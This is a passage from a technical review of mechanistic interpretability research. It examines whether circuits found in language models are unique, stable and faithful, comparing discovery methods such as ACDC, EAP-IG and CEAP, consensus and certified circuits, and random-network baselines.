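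The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. A likely explanation of why it can solve the task alone, though not one that Chen and colleagues give, is that with its other inputs set to zero, the head can't distinguish token positions and attends to all of them equally. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head lowers the wrong name's logit more. In the intact model, the same head works against the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit is accurate because of a computation that appears only after the ablation.

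### One copying task and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding two different circuits means that a model uses two mechanisms, using a task that should need only one. Each prompt lists five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four, and made three independent sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

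| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits for rare and common words look different, especially in the largest model. But two circuits for the same band, found with fresh prompts, differ almost as much. Most of the variation therefore comes from the extraction, and the frequency of the words adds only a little. (An overlap of 0.37 is still far above chance. Random circuits as sparse as those of the 1.4B model would overlap by about 0.014.)

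The last column comes from the most direct test of specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that occurred in only one. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73 points on the other bands, a carry-over of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The supposedly specialised edges therefore help with copying in general, a mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave a carry-over of at least 94%.

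They also found that edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy in the four larger models. In another experiment, which didn't use the circuits, they copied the model's internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. The output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, so these models represent the answer similarly regardless of word frequency.

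However, the circuits are not perfect substitutes. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation where it exists. Ten small transformers were therefore trained on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or use a table it had memorised. Six models learned both rules and kept them in separate components. Ablating attention heads in these models broke only the copying, while ablating MLP blocks broke only the use of the memorised table. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave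 no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separated, though nobody has shown that it would detect a subtler division in a language model.

### Testing more edges than the circuit contains

The apparent similarity and faithfulness of two circuits depend on whether the test keeps individual edges or whole components. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 99.

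In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. This 85-percentage-point gap was the largest among the five models, and the smallest was 22 points. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components. The resulting score is valid for the larger graph that the test ran, but not for the short list of edges that a paper may present as the circuit.

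Overlap has the same problem. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found share 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. The node overlap is only weak evidence that they are the same circuit with different wiring, because the circuits contain 68% and 73% of all the nodes in the graph, and random sets of nodes that large would overlap by about 54%.

### Disjoint groups of neurons that change an answer

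In an experiment from Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such an effect requires and whether other neurons could produce it. The study used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?"

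For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). A subset flips the answer if replacing its activations pushes the margin, here logit("Scar") − logit("Simba"), below zero.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Of these, questions where two disjoint subsets each flip it |
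|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset of neurons that flipped the answer when replaced had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

Simple arithmetic can produce two disjoint subsets even without two mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be split into three separate groups of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so whether disjoint subsets exist here depends on the model's confidence.

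The results fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a higher margin, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. These experiments also test what is enough to change an answer, and a group of neurons can be enough to spoil the answer "Scar" without being enough to produce it.

Part of the effect was general disruption. Activations copied from an unrelated question typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, almost enough to flip the answer. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B to zero on questions about capital cities. This lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had no effect, because those values were nearly constant across questions. The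 12 neurons therefore passed the usual comparison with random neurons, even though there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

Non-uniqueness matters in practice if a company must explain its model to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV). *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts who used a circuit to describe that logic would file compatible statements.

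The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

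A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves, which produced nine different statements. The most common (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers.

The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings give different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, it is

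$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 60 of 100 combinations agreed on one statement and the other 40 on another, the flip rate $F$ would be 0.485. Mahale found 0.732, so two analysts with different settings would report different statements almost three times out of four. If everyone used the same evaluation metric, the flip rate would still be 0.594. Fixing any other choice had a smaller effect, and fixing the random seed had almost none.

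Size accounts for much of this, because it is part of the statement and also affects which layers a circuit includes. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, the flip rate fell to 0.271.

As a baseline, Mahale drew 1,000 collections of random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones. Their flip rate was 0.677, lower than that of the real circuits, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks and so always leads to the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, with size still in the statement, the real circuits had the lower flip rate, 0.275 compared with 0.423 for random ones. The discovered circuits do contain information about the model, but not enough to make the statements agree.

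Mahale proposes a rule for regulators under which the filer declares which settings a competent analyst could defend and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The claim is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if the most common statement accounts for at least $1-\alpha$ of the results. The study considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the results, so the claim fails even at the 20% tolerance, which requires 80%.

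An advantage of the rule is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But a company could pass by declaring only a few similar settings or by making its statement vague. In Mahale's data, a version with only two possible statements reached 72.9% agreement. The rule also can't detect an error that every setting shares, such as modularity's tendency to merge small groups.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

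Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out the same computation, while Mahale concludes that they are "functionally uncorrelated". Both looked at whether two circuits get the same prompts right and wrong, and Mahale used Bayat Makou and colleagues' measure.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word | Choosing between two names |
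| What varied | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Discovery method | ACDC, one threshold per model | Gradient-based attribution, six objectives |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Overlap | 0.37 to 0.80 (averages by model) | Median 0.04 |
| Accuracy of circuits | 88% to 96% in the four larger models | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Prompts on which two circuits agree | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60% |

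The median overlap of 4% is mostly an effect of differences in circuit size. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. The sizes Mahale reports imply that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. Those pairs cannot overlap by more than 4%, so the median would have been low even if every smaller circuit had been part of every larger one.

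Accuracy matters even more. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size are about 51% accurate. If the test compares the two names, as is usual for IOI, that is roughly chance. The study could include these circuits because some of its metrics don't require a circuit to do the task alone. More than half of the 7,561 remaining circuits came from comprehensiveness, a metric that normally measures the damage from removing a circuit, and only 877 came from the sufficiency metric.

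These ten-edge circuits also account for about 87% of the disagreement that remains when size is fixed, calculated by multiplying the flip rate at each size by the number of pairs. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more never disagreed. The 27% flip rate is therefore a good reason to be cautious about what analysts can report using existing tools, but it is much weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the behaviour.

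The remaining conflict concerns Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect from their accuracies alone. Mahale found an average kappa of 0.015, with values between 0.016 and 0.047 when comparing circuits of equal size. A kappa near zero is unavoidable for circuits that guess and uninformative for very accurate ones. For example, if one circuit is right on all 100 prompts and another on 92, the observed and expected agreement are both 92%, so kappa is zero.

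The same correction changes how we should read the agreement among the Pythia circuits. If two circuits make unrelated errors, they would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 79\%$ of prompts when each is right 88% of the time, and on 92% when each is right 96% of the time. In the four larger models, unrelated errors would therefore produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92%, close to the 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. Kappa could be close to zero there too, but calculating it exactly would require the results for each pair of circuits.

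The two studies may therefore have found much the same thing. Circuits with different edges can all be accurate and still fail on different prompts. A single mechanism could explain this, because each circuit may be missing a few different minor edges and so fail on different borderline cases. Several mechanisms could also explain it. The transfer test rules out circuits that work only for rare or only for common words, but two different mechanisms that both copy words of any frequency would pass it.

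The comparison would be more decisive if it included only those of Mahale's circuits that do the task nearly as well as the full model. It would also help to compare the size of the logit difference on each prompt instead of whether the answer was right, because two circuits that are always right can still have their largest logit differences on different prompts.

### Redundancy in the model, arbitrariness in the method

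Circuits for the same behaviour can differ because the model has several routes to the answer or because the method makes arbitrary choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possibilities: repeated runs may return different edges, several subgraphs may satisfy the same criteria, and the model may contain several independent routes. They find direct evidence for the first two and say that only ablating multiple circuits could establish the third.

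If a model has two independent routes, removing either one should do little harm, as with the name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups. The two nearly disjoint IOI circuits do not show this pattern. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Removing the second circuit had almost the same effect. Each circuit works when everything else is set to zero, but neither compensates for the other's removal. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both, or the removal may disturb components that the remaining circuit needs. DiscoGP's completeness term also makes this outcome more likely. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits as alternative mechanisms that are active during normal operation, but this result gives no evidence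 that they are independent.

Removing any of the 75 Pythia circuits likewise reduced copying accuracy to below 0.5%. If there had been a complete second route outside the circuit, the model should have continued to copy.

Arbitrariness is easier to show, because a researcher can keep the model fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. The attention heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbering has no meaning, but ACDC visits them in numerical order. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and kept the threshold the same. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. Replacing the names in the IOI prompts with other names also changed EAP's circuits.

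Redundancy in the model and arbitrary choices in the method often both affect which circuit is found. For example, when either of two paths is sufficient for a behaviour, ACDC's visiting order determines which one it keeps. Reporting only that circuit hides the redundancy, and reporting only that circuits are unstable can make the redundancy look like noise.

Some of the variation arises because more circuits can meet a loose goal than a strict one. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two goals. When the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of circuits from different seeds overlapped by 0.34. When it only had to prefer the correct name, such as "Mary" over "John", the lowest overlap was 0.06.

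Whether an explanation has to be unique is partly a philosophical question. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. A circuit can likewise be useful without being unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets an engineer change it. Researchers need to rule out other circuits only if they claim that the model performs the task by means of this circuit, not merely that the circuit can perform it.

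## Sampling variance and the search for a stable core

Some of the disagreement between circuits is ordinary sampling error. Researchers usually want the circuit for a whole task, but they search for it with a limited set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, therefore treats a circuit as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. If $S(e, x)$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ on prompt $x$, a discovery method estimates the average effect over all possible prompts from a sample of $n$:

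$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i)$$

It then keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

Méloux and colleagues calculated these effects exactly for GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation is often larger than the mean. The error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 prompts would give errors of about 5% for the exact effects and 10% or more for EAP. These errors matter because each edge must be either included in the circuit or left out. If 200 edges have average effects within 5% of the cut-off, the choice of prompts largely determines which of them are included.

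### How much EAP-IG's circuits vary

To measure the variation in whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original set with replacement, so it contains about 63% of them, some more than once. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

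| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new prompts | Error, bootstrap | Error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |

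Across all models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual edges. But resampling prompts should not raise Llama's IOI error from 15% to 66%, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too.

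Some of these circuits are also very inaccurate. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts has not captured the behaviour, and its instability is weak evidence about circuits that have. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the clearest example of one that is fairly accurate but still changes with the sample.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. How hard this standard is to meet depends on the circuit's size. Llama's IOI circuit had seven edges, so swapping one edge for another lowers the overlap to $6/8 = 0.75$. GPT-2's perfectly stable circuit for subject-verb agreement had a single edge.

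### A less noisy score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation to EAP-IG's formula. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's output by the average slope over the steps between the two prompts, so every step gets equal weight, even if the output hardly changed during it. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change that occurred in that step:

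$$s_{\text{CEAP}}(u \to v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(x_u^{k+1} - x_u^{k}\right)^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\right|_{k}$$

Here $x_u^k$ is component $u$'s output after $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted input to the clean one.

Their counterexample to EAP-IG has two branches that add up to the output. Over three steps, branch A's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the slope is 1, 0 and 1. Branch A therefore contributes $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets about 1.11. Branch B's activation changes by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so it contributes 1, which EAP-IG calculates correctly. EAP-IG thus ranks A above B although B contributes more, while CEAP gives the correct values of 2/3 for A and 1 for B.

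Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such branches correctly. The proof applies when the output is a sum of separate branches, which is true of one addition to the residual stream but not of a whole transformer.

Tests of CEAP and EAP-IG used four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. Circuits found from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the usual five or so, and the improvement in overlap may be different with fewer.

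### Different wording, different circuits

A better score cannot remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them across prompt templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost no shared edges across groups. More prompts would give a more precise average of the two groups, but that average may not describe how the model handles either one.

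Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. Low edge overlap between circuits is weak evidence for this, since the copying circuits in Pythia also had different edges but worked on each other's prompts.

A transfer test is more direct, though Wu and colleagues describe only one pair of prompts. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones was 0.12 in the full model, 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the borrowed one. They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb forms. But the circuit may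 have had no effect, and the negative score may come from the corrupted prompt, which favours the wrong verb and sets the values of everything outside the circuit.

They also tested whether models with mostly zero weights use one circuit for all templates. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one coding task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another. The overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the sparser models may just reuse more of their components for everything.

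### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can also score terribly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how much the behaviour changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. If $Q$ is 0.50 for the model and 0.45 for the circuit, $U$ is 0.1. If the two values are 0.005 and 0.055, the gap is still 0.05 but $U$ is 10. On one prompt, $U$ was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit.

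The highest values of $U$ occurred mostly where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was close to zero, and the absolute gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this variation mostly harmless. They recommend summing $Q$ over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no effect to explain can't dominate the result.

### Keeping edges that survive different settings

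If circuits vary, an obvious response is to keep only what they have in common. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, where the analyst has to choose cut-offs for nodes and edges. CIRCUS has three steps:

1. Build one attribution graph for a prompt.
2. Prune it with $B$ different combinations of cut-offs.
3. Give each edge a stability score, which is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it, and keep the edges with a score of 1.

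Edges with scores from 0.5 up to 1 count as "contingent", and the rest as noise.

If the cut-offs simply ranged from strict to loose, each looser graph would contain all the stricter ones, and the edges common to all of them would just be those of the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this problem by combining a strict cut-off for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa.

With nine combinations, the consensus circuits kept 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. They were about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined. However, random edges from the combined graphs kept more weight than the consensus on 13 of Gemma's 50 prompts.

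The patching test is stronger evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched on influence and 34.2 for all the nodes in the combined graph. The consensus nodes clearly matter, but patching them produced only 57% of the shift from patching the whole combined graph. An edge's stability correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29).

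CIRCUS has no formal guarantee, and its scores cover only the cut-offs the analyst tried. All the pruned graphs come from the same attribution graph, so an error in that graph can appear in every one.

### Voting on random subsets of the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

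1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component makes it into the circuit.
4. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

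Suppose someone changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, step 1 deletes all of the changed examples, and the run then uses exactly the same data as before. The changes can therefore move a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 1/2$, which gives

$$r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$, this allows 50 changes. The proof shows only that the majority vote would stay the same, which is a narrower guarantee than Anani and colleagues' statement that the circuit remains unchanged. A component's share of the vote could fall from 91% to 60%, and the procedure would then abstain and drop it.

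The largest guarantees also need very high deletion rates. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for each GPT-2 task, so deleting each prompt with 99% probability leaves one on average and none in $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of subsets. The votes then mostly show what the discovery method finds on single prompts. An edge used on only 70% of prompts would fall short of the threshold, even if the model can't answer those prompts without it.

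On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to get every answer right, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the best for each task, which favours their method somewhat.

Their results on image models look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Certified circuits in ResNet-101 recognised 95% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 78% for the full model. However, the test for each circuit used only pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. A circuit that beats the full model by this much also doesn't reproduce the model's mistakes.

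### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Certified circuits can be stable without being faithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit's output differs from the full model's by at most $\delta$ for every input in a region around a given image. The method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and gives both the same input. A verifier, which is software that proves bounds on a network's output, then checks that the guarantee holds. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

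A second guarantee, for ablation, requires the circuit to stay within $\delta$ of the model when the components outside it are set to any values that inputs in the region could produce, not just to zero or the average.

On four image datasets, Hadad and colleagues compared this search with one that tested only sampled inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampled search stayed within $\delta$ throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. But finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, while the sampled search took less than a second. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the second guarantee.

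These were small image classifiers with circuits of about 5 to 66 components, and current verifiers can't handle large language models. Text also has no direct counterpart to a slight change in pixel brightness, since the smallest edit replaces a whole token.

| Method | What it guarantees | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCUS | Nothing formally; reports which edges survive the chosen cut-offs | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B |
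| Certified Circuits | The majority vote on each certified component survives up to $r$ changes to the dataset, with 99.9% confidence | GPT-2 small and three image models |
| Verified circuits | Output within $\delta$ of the full model's for every input, or every ablation value, in a region | Small image classifiers |

### When the common core no longer works

Keeping only the recurring edges can break a circuit if the model has alternative paths. In the earlier model, either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the answer. Suppose one run returns 18 edges shared by both routes plus 2 edges through A, and another returns the same 18 plus 2 edges through B. Both circuits give the right answer a probability of 90%. Their overlap is $18/22 = 0.82$, which meets the proposed standard for stability. But the 18 common edges leave out the edges through both heads, so the probability falls to 50%,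 no better than guessing between two answers.

Voting has the same effect. If half of the runs return path A and half return path B, each path gets 50% of the votes, and any rule that requires more than half drops both. Something similar may explain why the edges common to all conditions in the largest Pythia model kept only 14% of its copying accuracy.

Combining the circuits instead would work here, but not always. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Three of them are

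$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The network combines all six components with XOR, and the result is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ computes this perfectly, and so does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. They have no components in common, so their intersection is empty and always outputs 0. Their union computes $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is also always 0. Both circuits are faithful on every input, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works, but an analyst who merged them in either way would get a broken one.

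### Agreement between runs with the same bias

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mu}_e - \mu_e)^2\right] = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

Variance is the part of the error that changes from sample to sample, and bias is the part that remains on average. Bootstrapping measures the variance. If a circuit stays the same over 100 resamples, it is probably not a product of sampling noise, but the method could be making the same mistake every time. Wu and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect overlap score by returning the same circuit for every task, so they also checked that CEAP's circuits were faithful.

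Real methods can have this problem too. The high overlap that Sheng and Fu first found between two models' top attention heads came from how the program broke ties. A guarantee like the one in Certified Circuits doesn't help, because it applies to whatever the underlying method tends to find.

Even agreement between different methods can be misleading. In the model with heads A and B, EAP and exact single-head ablation miss both heads on every sample, so an analyst could cite two methods and any number of resamples as evidence that neither head matters.

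## Tests of whether a group is a real module

Stability does not show that a group is a real module, and no other single test does either. Researchers can instead work through a series of tests, each of which excludes one rival explanation:

| Step | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the settings in advance | The researchers tried many settings and reported the one that worked |
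| 2. Discover the group on some prompts and test it on others | The group fits accidents of the prompts |
| 3. Run the same method on randomised or untrained networks | The method finds such groups in any network |
| 4. Ablate the group and matched random groups | Any group of this size in these layers would do as much damage |
| 5. Replace the group's activations with values from other inputs | Ablation disrupts the model, but the group carries no information about the task |
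| 6. Measure the effects on other tasks | The group matters for everything |
| 7. Search for disjoint groups that do as well | The group is one of many that would pass |
| 8. Repeat with other settings and other training seeds | The result depends on one setting or one training run |

The first two steps work only if researchers take them before seeing any results. Steps 4 to 8 concern what the group does, but a module's parts must also interact more with each other than with the rest of the network. Step 3 should therefore include a comparison with a graph whose links are shuffled while each node keeps its degree.

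### Settling the claim before the experiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and colleagues, recommends that researchers state the behaviour and its inputs, the interventions whose results the explanation should predict, the kinds of explanation considered, and the measure of error. Researchers can still choose settings that favour the circuit they hope to find, but readers can then see what they chose.

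The settings should include exactly what the ablation removes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program meant to set single attention heads in GPT-2 small to zero. An attention block computes each head's output separately, then multiplies all the outputs by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a slice of the mixed result, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects measured with this program and with a corrected version had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Repeating the wrong ablation on new prompts would not have revealed the error.

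Separate test data matter because a group that wins a search usually owes part of its score to luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to false claims about small sets of attention heads. In one test, the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the rate that the claim required. Scoring every candidate on the same prompts still produced the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

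Tests on new prompts also vary in how much those prompts differ from the old ones. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their benchmark, and its IOI prompts contain names and objects that never appear in the public data. This is a harder test than randomly splitting one set of prompts.

### What the same method finds in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

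Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for interpretability. Keep the model's architecture, replace its weights with random numbers, and run the whole method again. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random networks, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.01 with 100.

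One test compares a trained model with randomly initialised copies of it. It has been applied to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. Probes can work on a random network because it passes on much of the information in its input words. Probes for the locations of places passed the test in the final layers of Pythia-160M, although most of their accuracy was already available from the input embeddings.

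These experiments did not include circuits. To test circuits, a researcher could search a random network for a subgraph that reproduces that network's outputs. If random networks yield circuits as small and faithful as those in trained networks, size and faithfulness are not evidence of a learned mechanism.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that does better on this check. The study used the method to look for interpretable features in three models, then repeated the search on untrained copies with random weights. None of 175 features reached the required score in two of the untrained copies, and 11 did in the third. However, the study used only one untrained copy of each model, so it could not measure how much such copies differ from one another.

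Other randomisations test narrower explanations. Re-randomising one layer shows whether the result depends on what that layer learned, and shuffling the task's labels shows whether the method would find a group even for arbitrary labels.

### Published circuits compared with random ones

The clustering that produced OLMoE's useless group of heads had beaten its null model, so researchers also need to test the particular group.

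*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, did this for six circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the correct circuits are known. The others were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and a circuit that completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions. There were three strict tests:

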